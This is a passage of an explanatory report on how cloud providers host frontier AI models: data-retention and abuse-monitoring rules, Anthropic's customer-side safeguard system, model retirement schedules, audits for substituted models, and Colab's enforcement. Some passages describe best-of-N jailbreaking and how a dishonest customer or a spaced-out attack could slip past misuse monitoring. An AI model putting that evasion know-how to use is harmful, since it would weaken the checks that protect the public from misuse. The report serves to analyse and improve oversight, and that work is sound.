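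In the copy of 23 October, AWS applied the new mode to Fable 5 as well and labelled `provider_data_share` "legacy". Customers who had already chosen the old mode could keep it, but AWS recommends switching. The old mode still satisfies Fable's requirement because AWS ranks it as more permissive than `aws_review`, although AWS says it no longer results in any sharing. A customer who does not switch leaves in place a permission that AWS could presumably use if it started sharing again.

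Customers can limit the effect of these modes. A company can turn on `aws_review` for a single project and keep zero retention elsewhere. It can also forbid its staff to choose any mode that allows human review, but it then loses access to Fable. Anthropic decides which customers may use Claude models with zero retention on Bedrock, although AWS holds the data.

### Did Bedrock data reach Anthropic?

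The published documents leave it unclear whether AWS sent any Bedrock traffic to Anthropic in June. AWS's launch post and documentation both described sharing traffic with Anthropic. However, AWS (2026) told customers in a shorter launch notice that Bedrock "keeps your data within AWS". Anthropic also wrote, in the July 2026 copy of its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, that retained Bedrock data stays in AWS. Anthropic uses "Covered Models" to mean the Mythos and Fable models and any later ones to which it applies the same rules.

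Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, noticed the contradiction within days of the launch. Writing for Securosis, he suggested that both statements could be true if the data was stored on AWS and Anthropic's classifiers and a few approved reviewers read it there. AWS's October wording does not resolve the question, because AWS said only that Bedrock does not share content with developers "today".

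AWS asked customers for permission to share their data with Anthropic, but the available records do not show whether Anthropic received any. There was little time for sharing at first because AWS withdrew both models after three days at Anthropic's request.

As of 23 November, Google's documentation still told customers, as it had in August, that they must enable sharing with Anthropic to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It also added "Model Providers" to the parties whose automated tools examine logged Advanced AI data, where the August version had named only Google.

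The 4 December 2026 copy of Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes Google's service differently, with retained data staying within Google's environment, as it does on Bedrock. Google's sentence may be outdated, since it does not mention the newer Fable 5.1, or Anthropic's tools may inspect the data inside Google's cloud, as Farris suggested for AWS. A customer for whom the difference matters would need a written answer from Google.

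Google also sells a version of Claude that Anthropic manages. Anthropic is the data processor for this version, as it is for Claude in Foundry, so the customer accepts Anthropic's handling of its data from the start.

### Anthropic's reasons and the objections

Anthropic argues that it cannot find some attacks by checking one request at a time. Its October 2026 article on data retention practices for Covered Models gives the example of "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also spread over many requests, and Anthropic says its systems can detect them only by analysing those requests together.

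An attacker who uses a company's stolen key may send requests that look like the company's ordinary work. A monitor is more likely to detect the misuse if it can compare those requests with the account's past traffic.

This is a good argument for storing some text, but it does not establish how much or for how long. Classifier scores alone may reveal repeated jailbreak attempts, but probably not a job split into harmless-looking parts. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) notes that Anthropic has argued for storage over "a meaningful period of time" without claiming that 30 days is necessary. Google Cloud has also cut its limit for Advanced AI, from 60 days in the May 2026 copy of its addendum to 30 days in the 30 July version.

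Farris mainly objected that Bedrock had lost its neutrality. He argued that companies chose it because AWS stood between them and the developers, and that without that separation it was Anthropic's own service "with fewer features". He also criticised how AWS introduced the change. A single command could change the setting for a whole account. Security teams had no warning, and AWS published its instructions for blocking the mode only after the launch post.

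AWS's autumn rules address part of this criticism, because Anthropic no longer receives the text. But they do not return the service to how it worked on 3 June, when nobody read prompts, because AWS employees now carry out the review that Anthropic requires.

For regulated companies, who reads their data matters as much as its storage. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* quoted a German practitioner on Reddit who called the June rules a "deal breaker". A commenter with health data asked whether Anthropic would sign the agreement that American law requires before a company handles patient records. Their employer used Bedrock because it had such an agreement with AWS. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic wanted the data for safety checks, not to train future models, though they still considered the compliance problem legitimate.

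These comments came from individuals, but large customers made similar complaints to Anthropic. To add a company that stores sensitive data, they had to notify their own clients and rewrite contracts. Many also work under rules on who may read privileged legal material, drug-safety reports or non-public financial information. Anthropic's safeguards include a small approved group of reviewers and a log they cannot alter, but these do not help a firm whose rules forbid outside readers.

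Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* (Bloomberg, November 2026) that Anthropic had acknowledged the policy would be unpopular and could hurt its business, especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI offers zero data retention to eligible customers of its most advanced models. It is also testing a system that would hide prompts and answers from OpenAI even while its models process them.

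### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic announced a compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that still stores traffic, but in the customer's own cloud storage. The customer can encrypt the stored traffic with its own keys, decide who has access and log every access.

The monitoring works as follows:

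1. The service sends a copy of each prompt and output to the customer's storage.
2. Automated systems scan a rolling window of this traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen credentials.
3. If they find a suspicious pattern, they alert the customer.
4. The customer's own staff look at the conversations and decide what to do.

Metz reported that the cloud service runs Anthropic's scanning software in occasional 15-minute sessions. Anthropic still requires customers to keep the data for 30 days. It receives an alert when the software finds something, but cannot open the conversations.

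The customer receives each alert as a "Safety Case". According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), a Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, and the customer can feed it into its existing security software. On Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud provider operates the safeguards, and the data never leaves the provider's environment. Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can read the conversations.

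Anthropic says it designed EFS with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Help Net Security noted in September that these were large buyers who had chosen to take part, and that a company that adopts EFS has to find staff to handle the alerts. Anthropic has not disclosed the length of the rolling window, which affects how far apart an attacker would need to space requests to escape notice.

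EFS entered public beta in late November 2026. It covers Anthropic's own platform, Claude Platform on AWS, Bedrock and Claude on Google Cloud. Help Net Security reported that Foundry support was "coming soon". By 4 December, Anthropic listed EFS as one of three special data arrangements for its own API. By then, the 30-day data retention requirement extended to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

EFS customers give up some features. On Anthropic's own API, they cannot submit new batches, which are large sets of requests that the service processes in the background. A customer that uses its own encryption key also cannot require a Covered Model to answer in a fixed data format.

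Eligible Bedrock customers were using Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention while they waited for EFS. According to AWS's November documentation, this arrangement ends on 31 December 2026. After that, AWS will keep their traffic for up to 30 days too, and it plans to let them use their own storage and keys.

### If the customer is the wrongdoer

EFS works best when the customer is the victim. If a thief steals a bank's key, or the bank's AI agent breaks into an internal database, the bank has good reason to investigate. It also knows better than Anthropic what its staff normally do.

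A malicious customer would receive the warning about its own conduct. It could ignore the Safety Case, or change its methods now that it knows what the system can detect. The same applies if the wrongdoer is an employee who handles the alerts. EFS removes the outside reviewer who could read the conversations and might have recognised the attack.

Live safeguards can still stop a dangerous answer. Even under its ordinary zero-retention agreements, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its Usage Policy. Its contract lets it suspend a customer it reasonably believes has broken the rules, and an EFS alert might support that belief.

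Acting on an alert alone is risky because most alerts could be false, even with an accurate classifier. In that case, Anthropic cannot tell a guilty customer from an innocent one without reading the conversations or asking the customer. Asking is unreliable because a dishonest customer would lie instead of explaining.

Anthropic limits the danger by restricting EFS to organisations it considers eligible. A large bank is less likely than an anonymous account to try to build a weapon. The choice of customers is therefore an important part of the safety system, but Anthropic's announcement does not give the eligibility criteria.

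EFS may also make it harder to compare activity across accounts, which Anthropic gave as a reason for storage. An attacker with keys stolen from five companies leaves traces in five separate stores, each possibly encrypted with a different key. Anthropic did not say in its announcement whether the automated systems can connect those traces.

### Models outside the monitoring

Many of the models the three clouds offer fall outside these monitoring systems. Microsoft's documentation covers only Azure Direct Models, a minority of Foundry's catalogue. Anthropic monitors Claude on Foundry, and for other models customers need to check the terms of each deployment.

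AWS describes its abuse detection as a feature of Bedrock, so it does not seem to cover models that customers deploy through SageMaker JumpStart. Google monitors its "Generative AI Services", but it is unclear from its abuse-monitoring documentation whether these include Model Garden models that customers deploy themselves. The hosts' use policies still apply to these customers, but a host that does not check the traffic has few ways to learn of a breach.

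## Updates and retirement: promises and tests

An application that calls a hosted model sends the model's name with every request. The company running the service decides which weights and software are used for that name, and for how long. AWS, Microsoft and Google publish rules on updates and retirement, and outside researchers have tested whether hosts serve the models they advertise.

### Fixed versions and moving names

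Developers often release several versions of a model under one general name. A dated version is labelled with its release date, as in version 2024-08-06 of OpenAI's GPT-4o. A customer who requests a dated version should get the same weights until the host retires it. Google Cloud added DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to its catalogue on 14 October 2026 and listed an improved version separately a month later, as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017. An application that requests DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash should therefore not receive the update.

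An alias is a name that always points to the newest version. In May 2026, for example, Google Cloud used `gemini-2.0-flash` as an alias for the fixed version `gemini-2.0-flash-001`. A customer who uses an alias gets improvements without changing any code, but an update can also change the model's behaviour in ways that break the application. For the Gemini 2.5 models, Google listed the same name as both the alias and the fixed version, so customers could not request a more specific one.

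On Foundry, the customer chooses an upgrade policy for each deployment. In April 2026, Microsoft offered three:

- upgrade as soon as a new default version is available;
- upgrade when the current version expires;
- never upgrade automatically, in which case the deployment stops working when the version retires.

Microsoft promises at least two weeks' notice before it makes a new version of an OpenAI model the default. With the earliest upgrade option, the model behind an application can change as soon as that notice ends. Customers can switch back until Microsoft retires the old version.

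Preview models are less stable. Microsoft warns that even their weights may change, and it moves customers to a newer version whether or not they want it.

### How much notice customers get

The periods below come from November 2026 copies of AWS's rules and May 2026 copies of Microsoft's and Google's.

| Service | Minimum time in service | Notice before retirement | If the customer does nothing |
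|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock, models launched before 7 September 2026 | 12 months | At least 6 months | Requests fail |
| Bedrock, models launched since | Until a date on the model's information page | 6 months or 45 days | Requests fail |
| Foundry, full releases | Usually 18 months | Date known from launch, then an email at least 60 days before | Replacement model or failure, depending on the deployment |
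| Foundry, previews | Typically 90 days | At least 30 days | Replacement model or failure |
| Google's stable Gemini versions | No general minimum | Date announced once the next stable version is out | Requests fail |

Under AWS's *Model lifecycle*, most new models on Bedrock get the six-month notice period. The 45-day notice period leaves little time for a bank or hospital that has to test a replacement before using it. OpenAI's own retirement terms, including exceptions for safety or compliance, apply to GPT-6.1 Sol instead, and AWS doesn't promise to keep it in service for any minimum time.

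Once AWS schedules a Bedrock model for retirement, new customers cannot start using it, and existing customers may lose access if they go 15 days without sending it a request. A company that runs a model only for its quarterly reports could therefore lose access well before the notice period ends.

For older models, AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* also allows the price to rise once at least three months of the notice period have passed. The developer sets the new price, so the developer can push customers towards a newer model even though AWS runs the service.

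When Microsoft launches a full release of a model, it sets a retirement date 18 months ahead, although some developers in the catalogue set a shorter life. After 12 months, it stops accepting new customers for that model. This rule applies to each Azure subscription separately, so a company already using the model cannot use it in a new subscription. Microsoft grants no extensions and may retire a model early, with shorter notice, because of security or compliance problems.

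Microsoft chooses a model's official replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement, because an earlier choice might be out of date by the time customers move. In the retirement schedule it published in early June 2026, GPT-4.1 had about four months left and no named replacement.

### Replacing a model automatically

When a model is retired on Bedrock, AWS does not move customers to another model. Applications that use it break until their owners notice and update them. Microsoft moves ordinary Foundry deployments to a replacement unless the customer has opted out, but customers who pay for reserved capacity have to move their deployments themselves.

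On 31 March 2026, Microsoft upgraded single-region deployments of two 2024 versions of GPT-4o to GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 had not been available for such deployments before, and Microsoft added it in eight regions as part of the upgrade. Customers could try GPT-5.1 earlier through a global deployment, but those whose data had to stay in one region could not have used real data for the test.

Google has gone further on its developer API, which is separate from its cloud catalogue. From 1 December 2026, Google redirects requests for `gemini-2.5-flash` to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and charges the newer model's price, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements.

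A failed request is easy to notice, but if the host substitutes another model, the application may keep running while it summarises a contract differently or formats a date in a way the next program cannot read. Automatic replacement suits a casual chatbot better than a system whose owner has to document how it was tested.

Fine-tuned models are harder to replace because the customer has to repeat the training on a new model. Microsoft allows more time for this and plans to serve fine-tuned copies of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o until October 2027, 18 months after it upgraded ordinary deployments. On Bedrock, customers can keep using a fine-tuned model during the notice period but cannot start new training on the same base model.

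### One model with several retirement dates

Cloud providers set different retirement dates for Claude 3 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* lists the model's shutdown date as 23 August 2026. AWS chose 10 September for most Regions, but 13 November for Seoul, Mumbai and Singapore and 27 November for its central Canadian Region.

Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)* confirms that Google sets the retirement dates for the Claude models it runs, so a Google Cloud customer who checks only Anthropic's schedule may have the wrong date. Foundry retires Claude on Anthropic's timetable.

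AWS's dates also seem to conflict with its promise to give at least six months' notice before retiring older models. It lists 10 October as the start of the notice period for Claude 3 Haiku in Seoul, Mumbai and Singapore, only 34 days before the model's retirement there. Other older Claude models have similarly short notice periods in some Regions. AWS does not explain the difference, but it may have notified customers before the listed dates.

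Providers can also postpone retirement dates. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, Google moved the retirement of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image from 2 October 2026 to 15 March 2027. It announced the change 18 days before the original date, by which time a careful customer would probably have paid for the migration.

Customers have found conflicting retirement dates for Google's text models too. The operator of a family wellness application wrote in a forum post, *Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*, that Google's email said the model would retire on 20 October 2026, while its documentation said 16 October. The operator had to keep data processing in Canada, but the recommended replacements ran only on American, European or global endpoints. Google made Gemini 3.8 Flash available in Canada on 9 November.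 The email had mentioned an "Extended Lifecycle Access" period, which may have covered the gap between the retirement date and that release.

Another customer asked in *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date* why Google's cloud platform would retire the model on 20 October when Google's developer API had no shutdown date for it. This customer ran large batches through a fine-tuned version, but according to Google's documentation, fine-tuned Gemini 3 models did not support batch processing. These accounts come from only two customers, but both had read the documentation and still could not plan their migration.

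### What can change under a fixed name

Microsoft promises that the weights of a full release are fixed and that security patches to the software running it do not affect outputs. Customers cannot verify either promise directly. Even if the weights stay the same, several other parts of a service can change the answers.

A host or developer may add or edit a system prompt. A single new sentence in it, such as an instruction to be brief, can change every answer.

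**Safety classifiers.** A stricter classifier blocks requests that the service used to answer. Anthropic added one to Claude Fable 5 before making the model available again. Changing Fable 5's safeguards also affects how often Claude Opus 4.8 answers in its place.

Developers often store each of a model's weights in 16 bits. A host can save memory by rounding the weights to eight or four bits, which is called quantisation. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits and 35 gigabytes at four. The rounded model costs less to run, but its answers may be slightly or noticeably worse.

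**Serving software and settings.** The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the serving software picks a token. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token. Other settings exclude unlikely tokens or discourage repetition. *API-TAIL* (2026), a proposal for detecting substituted models, notes that hosts usually choose these settings without documenting them.

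Software faults can also change a model's answers. In September 2025, Anthropic published an account of three faults in its serving systems that had worsened some of Claude's answers over the previous weeks, while the model names stayed the same. One fault sent requests to servers configured for a different length of prompt, and another sometimes excluded the most likely next token. Anthropic's routine evaluations had not caught the decline that users were reporting.

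### Checking a downloaded file

A user who downloads the weights can check them with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. The common SHA-256 function produces a 64-character fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the file changes. If the fingerprint the user computes matches the one the developer or hub has published, the files are identical for all practical purposes.

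This check can fail if someone takes over a developer's hub account and replaces both the file and its published fingerprint, so a careful user records the fingerprint at the first download. A matching fingerprint also does not show that the model is safe or good. The user's own serving software can still change the answers, but the user chooses when to update it.

Holding a copy of a model's weights also lets a user keep using the model after a cloud provider retires it. On 30 September 2026, AWS scheduled 26 open-weight models from nine developers, including Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek models, for retirement from Bedrock in March 2027. Customers can keep using these models by running the same weights on rented machines, an option they don't have with a retired Claude model.

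Customers and researchers have to use a managed endpoint's answers to infer which model is running, because they have no model file to fingerprint.

### How Model Equality Testing works

Language models usually choose words partly at random, so two identical copies of a model can give different answers to the same prompt. A tester therefore has to compare many answers from each copy. Gao, Liang and Guestrin's *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as the standard statistical problem of testing whether two sets of samples could come from the same distribution.

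The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the published weights on a trusted machine and collect several answers to each of a set of prompts.
2. Send the same prompts to the host's endpoint and collect its answers.
3. Measure how much the two sets differ.
4. Estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference that large.

To measure the difference, Gao and colleagues use a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy. It needs a way to score how similar two answers are, such as the number of positions at which they contain the same character. The squared discrepancy is then:

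average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If both sets come from the same model, answers should be about as similar across the sets as within them, so the result is close to zero.

Suppose a tester asks the reference weights and the endpoint the same yes-or-no question ten times each. The reference weights answer "yes" eight times and "no" twice, and the endpoint gives five of each. Two answers have similarity 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. The average similarity is 0.68 within the reference set (0.8² + 0.2²), 0.50 within the endpoint's set (0.5² + 0.5²) and 0.50 between the two sets (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5). The statistic is the sum of the two averages within the sets minus twice the average between them, or 0.68 + 0.50 − 1.00 = 0.18.

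To find out whether 0.18 is large, the tester can pool all 20 answers, split them at random into two groups of ten, recompute the statistic, and repeat this many times. About 35% of these shuffles give 0.18 or more, so the result is weak evidence of a difference. With 100 answers on each side in the same proportions, the statistic would still be 0.18, but far fewer than one shuffle in a thousand would reach it.

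Real tests use many prompts and longer answers, which reveal more than a single "yes" or "no". With an average of ten samples per prompt, Gao and colleagues' test had a median 77.5% chance of detecting the alterations they tried. They have also published a million model outputs, including some from quantised and watermarked versions, so that other researchers can develop better tests. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written.)

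In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints that offered four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave outputs that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. With a 5% false-alarm rate, chance would explain only one or two of them.

The result shows that differences were common at the time, but not that 11 hosts cheated their customers. A host might have quantised the model openly or used different serving software. The hosts have also had more than two years to change their systems, so the figure is weak evidence about the same services today.

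### The dispute over GPT-4 in 2023

In 2023, many ChatGPT users complained that GPT-4 was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 on the same tasks. In the paper's first draft, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

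Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that these figures showed a change in behaviour rather than a loss of ability. Every number in the first test was prime, so a model would score 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by always answering "not prime". They argued that the model had mostly switched its default guess. The June version's programs failed largely because the model had started putting formatting marks around its code, which the test treated as errors.

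Chen and colleagues later added non-prime numbers to the test. The March version scored 84%, so it had been doing more than guessing, but the June version scored 51%, close to what guessing would give. They attributed part of the fall to another change in behaviour, which was that the June version was less likely to reason step by step when told to.

The distinction matters to anyone judging whether the developer made the model less capable, but it may not matter to a company whose software runs the model's code automatically, because the formatting marks would break its product either way. The study also compared two dated versions that OpenAI offered side by side, so it is evidence that the versions differed, not that OpenAI secretly changed either one.

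### Audits for substituted models

Later research considers deliberate cheating by hosts, such as charging for an expensive model and serving a cheap one. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai and colleagues tested several ways of detecting this. Methods that used only the text of the answers worked poorly when a host quantised the model, used another model for a random share of requests, or recognised test questions and answered those with the advertised model. Comparing the probabilities the model assigned to each token worked better, but many services do not reveal these probabilities.

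Some developers test how other companies host their open-weight models. In 2025, Moonshot AI began publishing a comparison of hosts of its Kimi K2 model. The company sends the same requests to its own service and to the other hosts, then checks whether the model calls outside tools, such as a search function, when it should and in the correct format. OpenAI published a compatibility test for hosts of its gpt-oss models. These checks find faults that break applications, but the developer may compete with the hosts it rates.

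*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Model Equality Testing to three "shadow APIs", which sell access to well-known models without the developer's authorisation. The models that one reseller, labelled A, sold as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 both differed from OpenAI's official service on mathematics and science questions. A separate fingerprinting method also pointed to a mismatch. These results cover only unofficial resellers, so they are not evidence about Bedrock, Foundry or Google's catalogue. According to the study, passing the test does not certify a service, because the test covers only the prompts it used.

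A dishonest host may substitute another model for only some requests. If the substitute costs a tenth as much to run and answers 10% of requests, the host saves 9% of its costs, and an auditor who sends 20 prompts will get only about two answers from the substitute. *API-TAIL* addresses this problem for open-weight models. The auditor runs the advertised model locally, computes how likely it was to produce each returned answer, and looks for answers that are too improbable after allowing for temperature.

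*API-TAIL* also objects to comparing an endpoint with a single reference copy. An honest host may use a different temperature or system prompt from the auditor's, and its answers will then differ even though the weights are the same. A fair test would check whether any reasonable way of running the advertised model could have produced those answers.

*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, published in July 2026, presents IRIS, an audit designed for gateways, which are services that pass requests on to models from many developers. In the test below, each change applied to every request.

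| What changed | How often IRIS raised an alarm |
|---|---|
| Same model, slightly different temperature | 8% |
| Same model, very different temperature | 30% |
| Same model, temperature zero | 60% |
| Same model, reasoning effort moved between minimum and high | 61% |
| Different model | 78% |

The study's audit, IRIS, can tell a substituted model from the same model with a small change in temperature. But it flagged a change in reasoning effort, the setting for how long a model works on a problem before answering, almost as often as a different model. The study's conclusion that the audit can tell a substitution from an honest change of settings therefore does not hold for reasoning effort.

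Suppose an auditor examines 100 endpoints, of which five substitute another model, 20 use a different reasoning effort and 75 have a slightly different temperature. At the rates in the table, IRIS would flag about four of the five substitutes, 12 of the 20 and six of the 75, so only about four of its 22 alarms would be correct.

IRIS also estimates what share of the traffic another model is answering. When a different model answered all of it, IRIS estimated the share at 53% on average. An auditor who took that estimate literally would conclude that the host served the model it claimed to about half the time. The figures for a different model come from a pool of only three models, so they may not apply to others.

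An alarm can justify asking the host for an explanation, but the difference that triggered it could come from fraud, a lower-precision number format, a software fault or a setting the host forgot to mention. The host's records could show which cause applies, but auditors cannot see them. Proving intent would take evidence about what the host's staff knew and decided.

### Closed models have no public reference

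Anyone can run the published file of an open-weight model and use it as a reference. Claude, Gemini and most GPT models have no such file. A tester can compare Claude on Bedrock with Claude on Anthropic's own service, but if the answers differ, the tester cannot tell which service is at fault or whether the two use different classifiers and default settings. If the answers match, the developer might have made the same change to both.

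*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) works around the missing file by building a reference fingerprint for each model from a chosen endpoint's answers. Its main benchmark covers 16 models from ten families, including Claude and GPT. Such an audit can show that a reseller differs from the chosen endpoint, but the auditor has to trust that endpoint. The study counts an alarm as false only when the reseller uses the same settings as the reference, so its false-alarm rate would not cover honest resellers who use different settings.

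Ordinary users have even less access, since many see only a finished product and cannot set the temperature or choose the system prompt. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) proposes to detect model substitution using the short summaries that some services show of a model's reasoning, because outsiders can see these without special access. However, a host that controls the interface could stop showing them.

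A customer can save a model's answers to a fixed set of prompts and repeat the prompts every week. Comparing the answers would reveal a change in Claude or Gemini, though not its cause. The saved answers stop being useful when the version is retired, because nobody outside the companies that hold the weights can run the old model to check an earlier result.

Cai and colleagues also considered a technical remedy, trusted execution environments. These are protected areas of a processor that can produce a signed record of the software and model they have loaded. If the host ran the model on suitable hardware and the developer published a fingerprint, a customer could check the record against it, even if the model's weights stayed secret.

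## Hosted notebooks: rules and enforcement

The known cases of enforcement on Google Colab, the best-documented hosted notebook, involve forbidden programs and heavy use of Google's machines, and none resulted from what a user asked a language model.

### What the user gets

Google runs each Colab user's code on a virtual machine, a share of a larger computer that behaves like a separate one. According to the 15 October 2026 copy of Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* (FAQ), the machine is private to the user's account, and Google deletes it once it has been idle for a while. Free sessions last at most 12 hours. Subscribers to the Pro+ plan can run code for up to 24 hours if they have enough compute units, the credits that Colab sells.

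People use hosted notebooks mainly for the graphics processor. In *Running LLMs in Google Colab* (2026), the blogger datawookie reports that their own computer could not run a language model and that the cost of renting an AWS machine soon added up. Depending on availability, Colab's default tier offered an Nvidia T4 graphics processor or one of Google's own AI chips.

The user can then install software and download a model's weights. KoboldAI, an open-source project, offers a ready-made notebook for its program KoboldCpp. In the February 2026 copy of KoboldAI's *KoboldCpp on Google Colab*, the steps are:

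1. Choose a model from a list, or paste a link to a model file.
2. Press the play button, and wait while the notebook sets up the machine.
3. Open one of the links that appear. One leads to a chat page, and another accepts requests in the format of OpenAI's API.
4. Keep the Colab tab open and answer occasional captchas (tests that a person is present), or Google shuts down the machine.

According to KoboldAI, the free tier can run models with up to about 20 billion weights. The user gets something like a private managed endpoint, but no host or developer has placed a classifier in front of it.

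### What the host can observe

The operator of a managed endpoint can classify each prompt, but a notebook host receives code. The host can examine that code, the running programs, processor load, network traffic and the account's history. Some of these reveal forbidden activities quite well. For example, a cryptocurrency miner runs recognisable software and keeps the processor busy for hours.

They reveal much less about how someone uses a language model. Suppose two people load the same model in Colab, and one summarises lecture notes while the other writes messages for a romance scam. Both notebooks contain the same code, download the same file and put a similar load on the processor, and they differ only in the prompts and answers.

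KoboldAI, an outside project, tells its users that Colab can realistically see which model they run and how much they use it, but that Google would have to search the machine's memory to find their prompts, which KoboldAI doesn't expect it to do. This applies to notebooks where users type prompts into a separate chat page. If a user writes a prompt into the notebook itself, as in Pedro and VB's notebook for gpt-oss-20b, Colab saves the prompt, and normally the answer, to Google Drive along with the code. Google then stores the conversation as part of the user's document, even though it isn't collected for monitoring.

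Questions typed to Colab's built-in coding assistant, which is based on Google's Gemini models, are subject to much closer checks than questions put to a downloaded model in the same notebook. Google collects the prompts people send to the assistant, the related code and the output. Human reviewers may read them, and Google may keep them for up to 18 months in a form that it says it cannot trace to the user. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* also provides for automated and human checks for misuse of the company's own AI products.

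Colab's contract is less specific about inspecting users' code. In the *Google Colab Additional Terms of Service*, last modified in May 2024, Google (2024) makes the FAQ's restrictions binding but does not specify what its staff or systems may examine to enforce them. Users also accept Google's general terms and are referred to its privacy policy. Google states in the additional terms that it does not monitor or take responsibility for other companies' software and services that users connect to, which seems to include model hubs.

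### Colab's forbidden activities

In October 2026, Google still applied some restrictions to every Colab machine and others only to free use. The items below come from the April 2024 copy of Google's *Frequently Asked Questions*, so some may have changed since. Google does not give a reason for each rule, so the last column is an interpretation.

| Forbidden activity | Who it applies to | Likely main purpose |
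|---|---|---|
| Hosting files, serving media or running other web services unrelated to interactive computing | Everyone | Saving computing power |
| Downloading torrents or sharing files peer to peer | Everyone | Both |
| Connecting to remote proxies, which relay internet traffic | Everyone | Preventing harm |
| Mining cryptocurrency | Everyone | Saving computing power |
| Running denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic | Everyone | Preventing harm |
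| Cracking passwords | Everyone | Preventing harm |
| Using several accounts to get round limits | Everyone | Saving computing power |
| Creating deepfakes | Everyone | Disputed |
| Controlling the machine remotely | Free use | Saving computing power |
| Working mainly through a web interface instead of the notebook | Free use | Saving computing power |
| Training chess programs | Free use | Saving computing power |
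| Running workers for a distributed computing project | Free use | Saving computing power |

Google lifts the last four restrictions for anyone with a positive balance of compute units, so it is fairly clear that they exist to limit the cost of free use. A subscriber who uses up the balance becomes subject to them again. Restrictions that also apply to paying customers may still be about cost. For example, paying customers may not mine cryptocurrency, which suggests that Google sometimes bans a costly activity outright.

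Neither list mentions language models or restricts what users may ask them. Using a downloaded model to write a phishing email breaks none of these 12 rules, although Google's other terms may forbid it. Chatting with a harmless model through KoboldCpp's web page on a free account probably breaks one.

### The deepfake ban of 2022

Google added deepfakes to the list in May 2022. A deepfake is a realistic fake video or image, often made by putting one person's face on another's body. According to TechRadar's *Google is cracking down hard on deepfakes*, a developer known as chervonij noticed the change when he tried to train a model with the deepfake program DeepFaceLab. Colab displayed a warning that he "may be executing code that is disallowed" and that his use of Colab might be restricted in future.

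EMARKETER's *Google takes a stand on deepfake AI, bans training models in lab* reported that FaceSwap, another deepfake program, still ran without a warning. The two programs do much the same job, so Google's system probably detected DeepFaceLab specifically rather than deepfakes in general. The Decoder's *Google bans deepfake training in Colab* noted that far fewer people used FaceSwap, which may be why Google had not yet acted against it.

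Google did not explain how it detected the program. A spokesperson told TechCrunch, in remarks quoted by EMARKETER, that the company had automated systems against many types of abuse but could not describe them, because people would use the information to evade detection. Google's FAQ still gave the same reason in October 2026. The reason has some merit, since people can easily avoid a rule that depends on recognising particular code once they know which code triggers it. But the secrecy also keeps honest users from learning which line of a notebook caused a warning.

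Commentators disagreed about why Google banned deepfake training in Colab. One explanation was the harm deepfakes cause. MediaPost's *Google Bans Training For Deepfakes In Colab, Distancing Project From Porn* pointed out that DeepFaceLab's GitHub page linked several times to a deepfake pornography site, and that some people who made such videos without the subjects' consent credited the program. Matt Tora, a co-developer of FaceSwap, thought Google was protecting a scarce resource. The Decoder quoted him as saying that he was sad to see people lose a way to experiment with his code, but that the decision was understandable if it kept Colab available to the researchers it was meant for.

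At the time, it was unclear whether paying subscribers could still make deepfakes on Colab. By April 2024, Google had banned it for all users. That counts somewhat against Tora's explanation, because subscribers pay for the computing power their deepfakes use. It does not rule the explanation out, though, because Google also bans subscribers from mining cryptocurrency.

### Web interfaces and banned names

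Google's next well-known restriction was on image generators. Ivonblog's *部署至Google Colab* (2024), a Chinese-language guide, dates it to 21 April 2023, when a member of Colab's staff announced on Twitter that users would have to pay to run stable-diffusion-webui, a program that lets people generate images from a web page instead of writing code. According to the guide, Colab blocked free users as soon as it detected the program's name in their notebooks, and showed them the warning that DeepFaceLab users had seen a year earlier.

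Google states its motive clearly. It calls these web interfaces "popular and impressive" but says they need a lot of computing power, and that it wants to use the free tier to help people program. It acknowledges that free users who rely on them often lose their sessions.

The rule covers text as well as images. PygmalionAI, a developer of open-weight chat models, reported a stricter measure against its models in an undated notice that was still on its GitHub page in May 2024. It told users that Colab had banned "any mention" of PygmalionAI's name and asked them to run the models elsewhere. The notice gave no reason for the ban. Google may have objected to the models' content, the computing power they used or the web interface that came with them.

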